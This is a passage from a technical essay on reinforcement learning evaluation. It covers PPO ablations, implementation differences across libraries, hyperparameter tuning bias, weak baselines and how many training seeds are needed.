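The share of PPO's lead over TRPO that comes from the added code depends on which change the researcher makes first. On Walker2d, PPO beat plain TRPO by 501 points. Someone who starts from TRPO, switches to PPO's formula and then adds the code will credit the code with 557 points and the formula with −56. Someone who adds the code first will credit the code with 259 points and the formula with 242, almost half of the lead. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the code helped PPO's formula more than it helped TRPO's update on this task, and on Humanoid the reverse was true. A claim such as "80% of the gain comes from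 the code" therefore needs to state which change the researcher made first.

### What clipping does

PPO's clipping can't by itself keep each new policy close to the old one, though people usually describe it that way. When an update begins, the two policies are identical, so the ratio of new to old probability is 1 for every action and clipping has no effect. The first step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping. Its size depends on the learning rate and on how steeply the objective rises, and it can carry a ratio well past the usual upper limit of 1.2. Beyond that limit, an action with a positive advantage contributes no gradient, so the objective stops raising the action's probability but doesn't lower it again.

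Engstrom and colleagues checked this on Humanoid. The clipping formula is meant to control how far the policy moves at each update, but the largest ratios in both PPO and PPO-M repeatedly exceeded its limit. The average KL divergence stayed small in both, but in PPO-M it tended to rise throughout training, while in PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. The additions had therefore changed how far the policy moved at each update.

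In *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020) tested which additions have this effect by training PPO on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten seeds each. Without additions, PPO exceeded the intended KL limit, with large spikes on some tasks. Annealing the learning rate lowered the average KL divergence but left occasional spikes. Normalizing the advantages (rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1) removed the spikes but left the average about the same. On some tasks, the agent learned nothing without both. Advantage normalization is not among the nine additions, so a "minimal" PPO can still contain a part that matters a great deal.

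The most direct test is to remove clipping altogether. Engstrom and colleagues trained a version called PPO-NoClip and searched for the best additions to go with it:

| Program | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-NoClip | 2867 [2701, 3024] | 2371 [2316, 2424] | 831 [798, 869] |
| PPO-M | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |

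On Hopper and Humanoid, the intervals for PPO and PPO-NoClip overlap, so the experiment detected little difference from clipping. On Walker2d, PPO scored 425 points more than PPO-NoClip, and the intervals don't overlap. So clipping is unnecessary on some tasks, but these results don't show that it is useless.

For PPO-NoClip, the search chose a policy learning rate 5 to 7.5 times smaller than PPO's, depending on the task. Smaller steps also keep the policy from moving too far, which may be why PPO could manage without clipping.

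### Testing many choices at once

Engstrom and colleagues also tested individual additions, but only the first four on their list. Turning each one on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and they trained five agents for each combination at each of several learning rates. Reward scaling, initialization and learning rate annealing all markedly affected the scores, and the best agents needed them. They found no evidence that value clipping helped. Testing all nine additions this way would have taken 512 combinations, which was too many for them to run.

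In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) used much more compute. They wrote one program with settings for more than 50 implementation choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. When they set everything at random, the agents hardly learned, because one bad setting is enough to ruin a run. So they sorted the choices into eight groups, putting together those likely to affect each other. In each experiment, they tried random combinations of settings within one group and kept everything else close to OpenAI's PPO. They also varied the learning rate in every experiment, because it interacts with many other choices.

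For each option, the study reported the 95th percentile of the scores of all agents that used it. This is roughly the score a researcher would get by trying 20 random settings of the other choices in the group and keeping the best. An option therefore doesn't look bad merely because the other choices were badly set.

Their most surprising result concerns the policy's starting weights, which papers rarely mention. Making the weights in the last layer 100 times smaller raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. With small weights, the untrained agent chooses actions centered on zero, whatever it observes. (Their score averages the return over the whole of training, so the 66% reflects faster learning and not only a better final agent.)

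Some effects depended on the robot. Normalizing observations was crucial everywhere except on Hopper. Normalizing the value network's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Value clipping, which many libraries had copied from OpenAI's program, hurt performance at every clipping threshold tested.

Other results conflict with earlier work. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that tanh activations performed best and ReLU, another common function, performed worst. Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU and a close variant usually did best, but they changed one setting at a time and also tested other algorithms, so the two studies measured different things. A statement like "ReLU is better" may be true only when combined with the other settings in a particular program.

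This study also found more benefit from PPO's formula than Engstrom and colleagues did. The formula beat five alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. Plain policy gradient, which puts no limit on how far the policy moves, was worse on every robot. The comparison did not include TRPO, and it may favor PPO somewhat because the rest of the program was close to OpenAI's PPO. Still, both studies suggest that limiting policy changes matters a lot and that clipping is only one way to do it.

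### When the code departs from the paper

In the PPO case, the program contained the formula as well as the additions. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) reports a worse problem, with methods whose programs didn't do what their papers described.

"Baseline" has a second meaning here. It is a number that a policy gradient algorithm subtracts from its estimate of how good an action was, to make the estimate less noisy. The update from one action is

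(A − φ(s)) × ∇log π(a|s)

where φ(s) is the baseline for state s and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes action a more likely. Averaged over the policy's actions, ∇log π(a|s) is zero, so subtracting φ(s) reduces the noise without changing the average update. Several papers proposed a baseline φ(s, a) that also depends on the action, with a correction term to keep the average right. They reported much less noise and faster learning.

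Tucker and colleagues split the noise, measured as variance, into three parts. One comes from visiting only some of the possible states, one from trying a single action in each state, and one from seeing only one future after that action. The baseline can affect only the part that comes from the choice of action.

They then measured the three parts on a simple task with a moving point and on two simulated robots, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. When they estimated an action's worth from the full discounted return, the noise from what happened after the action was so large that even a perfect action-dependent baseline would barely have helped. Such a baseline would have helped with a less noisy estimator, but in practice baselines have to be learned, and the learned action-dependent baselines left about as much noise as ordinary ones.

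To find where the published gains came from, Tucker and colleagues read the code for three of the methods, Q-Prop, Stein control variates and LAX. In each, small implementation decisions changed the average update, which the papers said the method would leave unchanged. These decisions introduced bias but reduced noise, and when Tucker and colleagues tested variants of the methods, they found that the decisions were crucial to the good results.

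The programs did score higher, but the papers' explanation for the gains was wrong, and anyone who implemented the methods from the papers alone would probably have missed the improvement. Four of Q-Prop's five authors also worked on this study, which was possible only because all three teams had published their code.

### One algorithm from several libraries

Researchers often take the algorithm they want to beat from a public library. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO from three codebases with the same settings and five runs each. The table gives the average return and its standard error.

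| TRPO program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

Of the three TRPO implementations, OpenAI's scored highest on Hopper and lowest on HalfCheetah. In the same experiments, PPO scored 2790 on Hopper and 2201 on HalfCheetah. A comparison with OpenAI's TRPO would therefore show a tie on Hopper and a tenfold lead for PPO on HalfCheetah. PPO would score much higher than rllab's TRPO on both tasks, and about the same as the original TRPO code on both.

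A single library's scores can also change between versions. ICLR Blog Track collected Breakout scores for three versions of OpenAI's PPO: 274.8 for the 2017 version, 114.3 for a 2018 rewrite, and 409.3 for the final version in 2020. The scores come from separate sources, so other differences may have contributed. On Hopper, all three versions scored between about 2,250 and 2,450, so testing on that task alone would not have revealed the large differences on Breakout.

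More recent work shows that mature libraries still produce different results. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used differential testing, a software engineering method that gives several programs the same input and compares their outputs. They gave five PPO programs the algorithm's published settings as input and ran them on 56 Atari games, with five agents per game.

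Agents from Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI Baselines beat a professional human tester in 50% of runs, while agents from RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their poor result to a misleading documentation example that Hundal and colleagues had followed. The algorithm's code may have been fine, but other users could have followed the same example.

The three good PPO programs did about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three such differences, so the weakest of the nine may not be real. Others are far too large to be due to chance. On Atlantis, OpenAI Baselines scored about 2.09 million, while the other two scored 0.88 and 0.95 million. OpenAI's program scored higher because it used an older library that let games run longer than 108,000 frames. With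 the same limit as the others, its score fell to 0.85 million, and the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis also disappeared. The programs still differed on six games.

The programs also clipped gradients with different functions, and one averaged gradients across several processes. When Hundal and colleagues switched these features off, the gaps in scores did not change. A reader who finds a difference between two programs therefore can't assume that it explains the gap in their scores.

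Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments by Islam and colleagues on DDPG settings, using a different DDPG program, to see whether the choice of program could change a study's conclusions. The largest batch size was still the best, but the other two results changed. The network size that had clearly been best now tied with a smaller one, and the scale of the rewards no longer mattered. Hundal and colleagues call these two results "flipped", but in both cases the setting that had been best now tied with others rather than losing to them.

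*How Stable are Baselines* (Janssens, 2025), a master's thesis, gives more reassuring evidence about rankings. It compared PPO, TD3 and SAC across three libraries. The same algorithm with the same settings could score very differently in different libraries, but the order of the algorithms mostly stayed the same. The order changed when each library used its own default settings. With only five runs per experiment, small changes in order would be hard to detect. Even so, comparing algorithms from the same library with matching settings seems to remove much of the risk of a misleading ranking.

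### Why one ablation may not settle the matter

An ablation measures a component's effect in one setting, but that effect can be very different in another. Reward scaling is an example. In its simplest form, it multiplies every reward by a constant. Henderson and colleagues tried this with DDPG and found large effects that varied with the task and the constant. On HalfCheetah, very small constants stopped the agent from learning, and adding a normalization step inside the network changed the effect of scaling.

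Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, ran a clean version of this test on Catch, a small game in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo trained A2C, a simple policy gradient method that also learns values, with and without PopArt. PopArt normalizes the value network's targets and adjusts its last layer so that its predictions stay the same. Each score below is the average over 12 seeds after dropping the highest and lowest quarter. Random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1.

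| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt's effect depends on the scale at which it is tested. At the normal scale, it does slight harm. At 1,000 times that scale, the agent plays perfectly with PopArt and learns nothing without it. At a thousandth of the normal scale, PopArt appears to do nothing.

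The failure at the small scale may come from the fixed bonus that Luo's A2C also receives for keeping its actions random. When the rewards shrink by a factor of 1,000, this bonus can outweigh them, and normalizing the value targets would not fix that.

The effect of an implementation choice also depends on the task. On a simplified version of Breakout, A2C without PopArt kept at least three quarters of its normal performance when Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. On a simplified version of Freeway, it lost more than 99% of its normal performance at factors of 0.01 and 0.1.

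### How to run an ablation

Suppose a researcher has a new method that beats PPO and wants to know which part of the program deserves the credit. These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. List every difference between the two programs, including those that seem too small to matter. Compare the code itself, because the papers will leave things out. Check the environment settings at the same time, since the cause may be a time limit, as it was on Atlantis.
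2. Put both methods into one program, with a switch for each difference. Everything without a switch is then the same for both.
3. Set the switches to match the published baseline and check that the program reproduces its published score. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this with PPO before they changed anything. If the score is too low, any lead over it means little.
4. Test combinations. For one new algorithm and one bundle of code changes, this means all four programs in a two-by-two table. Removing one part at a time from the finished program can miss a part that works only with another, or two parts that do the same job.
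5. If there are too many switches for every combination, group the ones that are likely to interact and sample combinations at random within each group.
6. Tune the learning rate again for each combination, with the same amount of search for each. A component can look essential only because the learning rate suited the program that contained it.
7. Report the score of every combination with its confidence interval, and give each effect its sign. A single figure for "the effect of the code" would have hidden the fact that PPO's formula helped on Walker2d and hurt on Humanoid once both programs had the additions.
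8. Measure the thing that the method is supposed to change, as well as the score. For PPO this is the distance between successive policies, and for an action-dependent baseline it is the noise in the updates. If that quantity doesn't change, the paper's explanation is wrong even if the score went up.
9. Repeat the main comparison on tasks with different reward scales and different dynamics, and say where the effect disappears.

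The two-by-two table for PPO and TRPO required training at least 960 agents, with at least 80 for each of four programs on each of three tasks, not counting the search for settings. A team with less computing power can still list the differences, put both methods in one codebase and run the four combinations on fewer tasks, with wider intervals. A reader can do part of the work without training anything, by checking whether the paper's baseline has the same additions as the new method.

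## Checking the tuning and the baselines

Even when two methods share an environment and all their supporting code, one can lose because nobody tuned its settings. Researchers have a strong incentive to try many settings for their own method, but they may run the baseline with only its defaults or with settings copied from an older paper.

A single bad setting can ruin a baseline. In tests by Henderson and colleagues, PPO averaged 2790 on Hopper with a policy network of two 64-unit layers, but only 61 when the layers were changed to 400 and 300 units. Both sizes were common in published work. TRPO from the same library averaged 2828 with the small network and 2909 with the large one, so the two algorithms look about equal with the small network, but TRPO scores almost 50 times as high with the large one.

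The large network made each PPO update move the policy about 34 times as far, measured by KL divergence, and Henderson and colleagues suggest that a different learning rate or clipping range might compensate. The same network raised DDPG's average on HalfCheetah from 4198 to 5579. Giving every algorithm the same settings can therefore be unfair, because settings that help one algorithm can severely hurt another.

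### Why the best of several scores is too high

In its simplest form, tuning means training with several settings and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a researcher tries ten settings that are all equally good, with a true average score of 100. Each measured score also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the measured score of setting i is 100 + 10Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable, and the best of the ten is

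100 + 10 × max(Z₁, …, Z₁₀)

One Z is below a level z with probability Φ(z), so all ten are below it with probability Φ(z)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, so z is about 1.5. The best score is therefore above 115 half the time, and its expected value is 115.4. If the researcher trains the winning setting again with new seeds, the expected score is 100.

The excess grows with the number of settings and shrinks when the researcher averages several runs of each:

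| Settings tried | Expected best, one run each | Expected best, four runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105.6 | 102.8 |
| 5 | 111.6 | 105.8 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 107.7 |
| 100 | 125.1 | 112.5 |

This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with the measured score as the proxy and the true score as the goal.

If two methods both average 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the researcher tries ten settings of the new one but runs the baseline once at its defaults, the new method will lead by about 15 points on average. Trying ten settings of each removes this bias only if their scores vary equally. If one method had a standard deviation of 20, its best score out of ten would average about 131 instead of 115, so comparing best scores favors erratic methods.

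In practice, some settings are better than others. If the true averages of the ten settings also varied with a standard deviation of 10, the winner would score about 122 during tuning and 111 when retrained, so half of its apparent gain would be real. Tuning is therefore worth doing, but the winner's tuning score is not the one to report.

### Settings that fail on new seeds

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) tested whether tuned settings keep their scores. One task was Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip up to a given height. The score is the number of steps this takes, up to a limit of 500, so lower is better.

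Eimer and colleagues searched for good PPO settings with several automatic tuners. Random search draws settings at random and keeps the best. DEHB gives many settings a short trial, trains the promising ones for longer and combines them to create new candidates. The researchers repeated each search several times, scoring every setting on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, and then retrained the winning settings on separate test seeds.

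| Tuning seeds | DEHB, in tuning | DEHB, test seeds | Random search, in tuning | Random search, test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

Random search behaves roughly as the calculation predicts. With one tuning seed, the winner's tuning score is much better than its actual performance, but using more seeds mostly closes that gap. The settings DEHB found had the best tuning scores, but they did far worse on new seeds, and using more tuning seeds didn't help.

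Eimer and colleagues attribute such gaps to overfitting, meaning that the tuner found settings that suit the tuning seeds in particular. But lucky seeds alone can hardly explain DEHB's result with five seeds. The chosen setting averaged 79 steps in tuning, so it must have succeeded on all five seeds, yet it averaged 465 on new seeds, so it must fail on most of those. A setting that succeeds on one seed in ten would succeed on five in a row about once in 100,000 attempts, and DEHB made far fewer attempts than that. Something else may have differed between tuning and testing. The Acrobot figures are therefore good evidence that a tuned score may not hold up, but a poor estimate of how much selection alone inflates it.

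Whatever the cause, the remedy is to choose settings on one group of seeds, train again on another group and report only the second result. Researchers should do this for every method they compare. Eimer and colleagues warn that it is unfair to report a new method's results on the seeds used to tune it and the baselines' results on fresh ones.

They also found that tuning only two or three familiar settings, as many researchers do, is seldom enough. They varied one setting at a time across several algorithms and tasks, in 126 cases. In only 7 did the worst value score within one standard deviation of the best. One or two settings usually mattered most, but these differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot and the clipping range on Pendulum, another simple control task.

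### Whether good settings carry over

Researchers who don't have the resources to tune a baseline often borrow settings that worked elsewhere. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested when this is safe. They trained two relatives of DQN on 26 Atari games, with five seeds for each setting and about 108,000 runs in all. The agents were Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), a version of Rainbow with settings chosen for short training, and DrQ(ε), a version of DQN tuned for the same purpose. Each run lasted either 400,000 frames of play (100,000 decisions) or 40 million frames.

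For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values and checked whether the order stayed the same when they changed the agent, the amount of training or the game. They scored this by taking the gap between each value's best and worst rank, dividing it by the largest possible gap, and averaging over the values. A score of 0 means the order never changes. If three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 on one game and 3, 2, 1 on another, the gaps are 2, 0 and 2. The largest possible gap is 2, so the score is the average of 1, 0 and 1, which is 0.67.

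Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, but mostly not between the two amounts of training, and least of all between games. On Kangaroo and Gopher, the best and worst batch sizes could swap places. The most surprising case was the small constant in Adam that mainly prevents numerical errors. For DER, its best values after 100,000 decisions were no longer the best after 40 million frames.

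The encouraging result for agents is limited, because both agents are forms of Q-learning. The result for games matters more widely because researchers often tune on three to five games and then test on the full set, so the choice of tuning games can favor one method over another.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much an algorithm depends on being tuned separately for each task. They first rescale the scores on each task, so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. An algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity is then

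(average score with the best settings for each task) − (average score with the best single group of settings for all tasks)

Suppose settings A score 1.0 on Hopper and 0.2 on Swimmer, while settings B score 0.4 and 0.9. Tuning for each task gives an average of (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. The best single choice is B, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. A reader who saw only the 0.95 in a results table couldn't tell how much of it depends on retuning for each task.

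Adkins and colleagues applied this to PPO on five simulated robots. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, which makes 625 combinations, and ran each combination 200 times per robot. They also tested six variants of PPO that add some form of normalization, bringing the total to more than 4.3 million runs. All three ways of normalizing the advantages raised the tuned score, but they also raised the sensitivity, even though many people expect normalization to make an algorithm easier to tune. For two of the three, sensitivity rose by more than the score did. None of the six variants clearly improved both the score and the sensitivity.

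A published gain from such a change may therefore only reach people who retune for every task. The size of the effect depends on the tasks and the range of values, and Adkins and colleagues point out that adding easy tasks could make an algorithm look less sensitive. They also left out combinations that broke down in more than 10% of runs and, for the rest, averaged only the runs that didn't break down, which hides some of the risk of a bad setting. The measure also needs many runs because it picks the best combination separately for each task. With only a few noisy runs, the first average would be too high, and the algorithm would look more sensitive than it is.

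### Weak and missing baselines

Even a careful researcher can inherit a weak baseline from the literature. Islam and colleagues found that TRPO and DDPG did best on HalfCheetah with the 400-and-300 network, but two papers that used these algorithms as baselines chose a different size. Reported scores for the same baseline also varied widely. On Hopper, the Q-Prop paper reported a best average return of 2486 for TRPO after 30,000 episodes, while Islam and colleagues reached 3442 after about 25,000. The two papers' TRPO results on HalfCheetah were in line with each other, so a baseline that is weak on one task can still be sound on another.

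Sometimes the strongest baseline is missing altogether. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest method that could solve the usual MuJoCo tasks. Their policy has no neural network. Each action is a weighted sum of the robot's observations, and the weights start at zero. The program then repeats these steps:

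1. Draw several random directions in which to change the weights.
2. For each direction, run one episode with a small change that way and one with the opposite change.
3. Move the weights toward the changes that earned more reward, in proportion to the difference.

Mania and colleagues added a few refinements, such as normalizing the observations and dividing each step by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table shows the highest average reward within a million time steps. They read the PPO and TRPO scores off graphs in the PPO paper.

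| Task | Random search | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 361 | about 110 | about 120 |
| Hopper | 3047 | about 2300 | about 2000 |
| HalfCheetah | 2345 | about 1900 | about 0 |
| Walker2d | 894 | about 3500 | about 1000 |

This comparison has some of the faults it exposes. Mania and colleagues tuned random search for each task on the same three seeds they reported. During training, they also removed the bonus for staying upright, because robots trained with it learned to stand still, but they kept it when measuring the final scores. The published methods may have been trained with the bonus. When Mania and colleagues trained with the chosen settings on 100 new seeds, random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d.

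The results show that a weighted sum can score thousands of points on Hopper, so a high score there is little evidence that a complicated algorithm was needed. They don't show that random search is the best method, because soft actor-critic scored more than twice as much on HalfCheetah in a longer comparison.

Mania and colleagues also question claims that a method learns from little data, because researchers usually count only the episodes in the final run and not those they used to find the settings. In one version of random search, the program ignores the least successful directions, and the researcher chooses how many to keep. With this extra setting, the number of episodes needed to reach a target score on Walker2d fell from 89,600 to 24,000. Some of that gain may be real, but keeping all the directions gives back the original method, so the tuned version can only match or beat it on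 the tuning seeds. Any extension that a researcher can switch off has the same advantage over the method it extends, which is one more reason to judge both on new seeds.

### Baselines chosen for a different amount of data

The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent only 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games. It began in 2019, when Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, a method that learns a model of the game. SimPLe beat Rainbow, the best-known algorithm of the time, but Rainbow's settings came from training on 200 million frames. Van Hasselt and colleagues then retuned Rainbow for the small budget. Obando-Ceron and colleagues recount that this retuned version, called DER, beat SimPLe.

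Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that retuning solved only part of the problem. Researchers kept comparing new methods with Rainbow and related algorithms because those had done best on 200 million frames. These algorithms learn the whole distribution of possible returns for each action, which takes more data than learning the average. Korkmaz says the comparisons left out dueling, a simpler design from 2016 in which the network separately estimates the value of a state and the advantage of each action.

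Korkmaz trained seven older algorithms on Atari 100k. In the scores below, 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a human tester. The 20th percentile shows how an algorithm does on its weaker games.

| Algorithm | Median game | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritized replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
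| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Of the algorithms compared, only C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn whole distributions. Dueling's median score across games was more than twice that of any other algorithm, but its mean score ranked third, so its lead depends on which summary is used.

The clearest example is DrQ, which adds data augmentation (training on altered copies of the screen images) to a dueling network. Its original paper reported a gain of 82% over DER but did not compare DrQ with plain dueling. Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over dueling at 11%, but found dueling 15% ahead when using scores from a later reimplementation of DrQ. Either way, much of the original 82% seems to have come from the choice of baseline.

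Korkmaz ran all the low-data baselines with DrQ's settings. This makes the comparison between DrQ and dueling cleaner, but it may have put C51, QR-DQN and IQN at a disadvantage, since those settings were chosen for a dueling network. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that good settings mostly carry over between two similar agents, which makes a disadvantage less likely but doesn't rule it out. The results therefore support including dueling as a baseline more strongly than they support the claim that dueling is better than the other three with little data.

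Korkmaz also proves a theorem about why rankings can reverse. It concerns regret, which is the total reward an agent loses, over all its episodes, by not playing perfectly from the start. The agent estimates values as a weighted sum of d fixed features. The features can't represent the values exactly, and I measures how badly they fit. An earlier result by Zanette and colleagues says that, after K episodes, the best achievable regret in the worst case is roughly proportional to

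d√K + √d × I × K

The first term is the loss from having to learn the weights, and the second is the lasting loss from a poor fit. For example, a small model might have d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one d = 100 and I = 0.001. The small model is better with little data. After 40,000 episodes, the formula gives a loss of about 14,600 for the small model and 20,400 for the large one. With much more data the large model is better, and after a million episodes its loss is about 110,000, compared with 326,000 for the small one.

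Korkmaz's theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, with the small model having the advantage below one threshold of data and the large model above another. It assumes episodes of fixed length, no discounting, and features that don't change during training, and it describes the worst case over a specially constructed class of tasks. It doesn't cover Atari agents such as dueling and C51, which learn their own features with deep networks. Korkmaz concludes that performance with plentiful data carries no relevant information about performance with little, but this goes further than the proof, which shows only that a ranking can reverse. Experiments are needed to find out whether rankings do reverse on Atari.

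### A fair tuning procedure

A researcher comparing a new method with baselines can avoid most of these problems by fixing the rules before the first run:

1. Include the method that the new one extends, a simple method, and the strongest known method for the same amount of training data. A method that is strong with 500 times as much data is not a substitute.
2. Write down the range of values to try for every hyperparameter, using the same range wherever two methods share one. Search many hyperparameters at random instead of trying every combination. Three values for each of seven hyperparameters would already make 2,187 combinations.
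3. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, and count the informal ones from early development. If the new method has extra settings, their cost comes out of the same budget. This doesn't have to be expensive. On a set of video games called Procgen, Eimer and colleagues used DEHB with a budget of 64 runs and did slightly better, on new seeds, than settings that had taken 810 runs to find.
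4. Score each setting on several tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues recommend at least five, even though more than three didn't always help in their own tests.
5. Plot the score against each important hyperparameter. If the best value lies at the end of the range, the search may have missed a better one, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out, and the range should be wider.
6. Check that each tuned baseline at least matches its published score under the same conditions.
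7. Decide whether to tune for each task or to use one group of settings for all tasks, and do the same for every method. Reporting both results also shows how sensitive each method is.
8. Fix the settings, train every method from scratch on new seeds, and report those runs only. If a disappointing result leads to more tuning, the test seeds have become tuning seeds, and the final comparison needs fresh ones.
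9. Publish the ranges, the budget, both lists of seeds and the final settings, along with the code that did the tuning.

For example, with 120 runs per method on a task, a researcher could try 20 settings on 5 tuning seeds each and keep the last 20 runs for new seeds. Using all 120 for the search would probably produce a higher score, but it would leave no runs to check how much of that score was luck.

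## Checking the number of runs and the summary statistic

Retraining with the chosen settings on new seeds removes the bias from tuning, but the average score still depends on which seeds the researcher used. The resulting error is larger when the runs differ more or when there are fewer of them. When a benchmark has many tasks, the researcher must also choose how to combine the task scores into a single number, and the mean and the median can rank the same algorithms differently.

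### Why runs differ

Nagarajan and colleagues used their deterministic Breakout program to measure how much each source of randomness matters. They let one source vary at a time, kept everything else fixed and trained five agents in each case. The table shows the scores at the end of training.

| What varied | Average score | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
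| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Choice of past experience for each update | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor (GPU) | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

The GPU row is the most surprising because those five agents had the same seeds, starting weights and game. They differed only in rounding errors, which grew into a 12% spread by the end of training.

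The order of the other rows is less certain. If scores follow a normal distribution, five runs only narrow the true standard deviation to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the measured one. Nagarajan and colleagues could distinguish the variance due to starting weights from the variance due to GPU rounding only at a lenient 10% significance threshold, and could not distinguish it from the variance due to exploration.

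Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained the Atari agent DER with 100 different seeds, then trained it again with the same 100 seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

Testing adds noise of its own, because a finished agent scores differently from one game to the next. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, separates this noise from real differences between training seeds and from differences in the difficulty of the maps. In the simplest case, with N runs and E test games per run, the variance of the reported average is

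(variance between runs) / N + (variance between games) / (N × E)

Suppose the standard deviation is 50 between training runs and 100 between test games within a run. Five runs with 100 games each give an average with a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 22.8. Playing 10,000 games per run lowers this only to 22.4, while spreading the original 500 games over 20 runs lowers it to 12.0. More test games can't make up for too few runs, and repeating only the evaluation doesn't measure the variation between runs, which usually matters most.

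### Ten runs of one program

Henderson and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of this variation. They ran TRPO on HalfCheetah with ten seeds and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016 when averaged over the course of training. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference, and here there was no real difference because the two groups differed only in their seeds.

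Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues don't say how they chose their split. If ten scores follow a normal distribution, the averages of two randomly chosen groups differ by about 0.5 standard deviations. The averages of the best five and the worst five differ by about 1.5 standard deviations, and a t-test on those two groups typically gives a p-value of about 0.008. A researcher who looked for a split with a large difference would usually find one that passes the 5% threshold.

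A fairer test would compare the observed gap with the gaps from all 126 splits. Even the most extreme split would then have a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008. So if someone picked the split after seeing the scores, the published 0.0016 overstates how unusual the result is. The experiment shows how far apart two five-run averages of the same program can be, but not how far apart they usually are.

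It is still a good warning against reporting only the top few of an algorithm's many runs, a practice that Henderson and colleagues found in published work. With ten normally distributed scores, reporting only the best five raises the average by about 0.74 standard deviations.

### How many runs are enough

A 95% confidence interval for the average of n runs extends t × s/√n to each side, where s is the measured standard deviation and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. In units of s, the interval extends this far:

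| Runs | Distance to each side of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.3 |

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured the same pattern in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe robot control. Their intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the team chose ten. The number of runs at which the narrowing slows may still be too few, because the number needed also depends on how large a difference the researcher wants to detect.

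To detect a true difference Δ between two methods whose runs have standard deviation σ, each method needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

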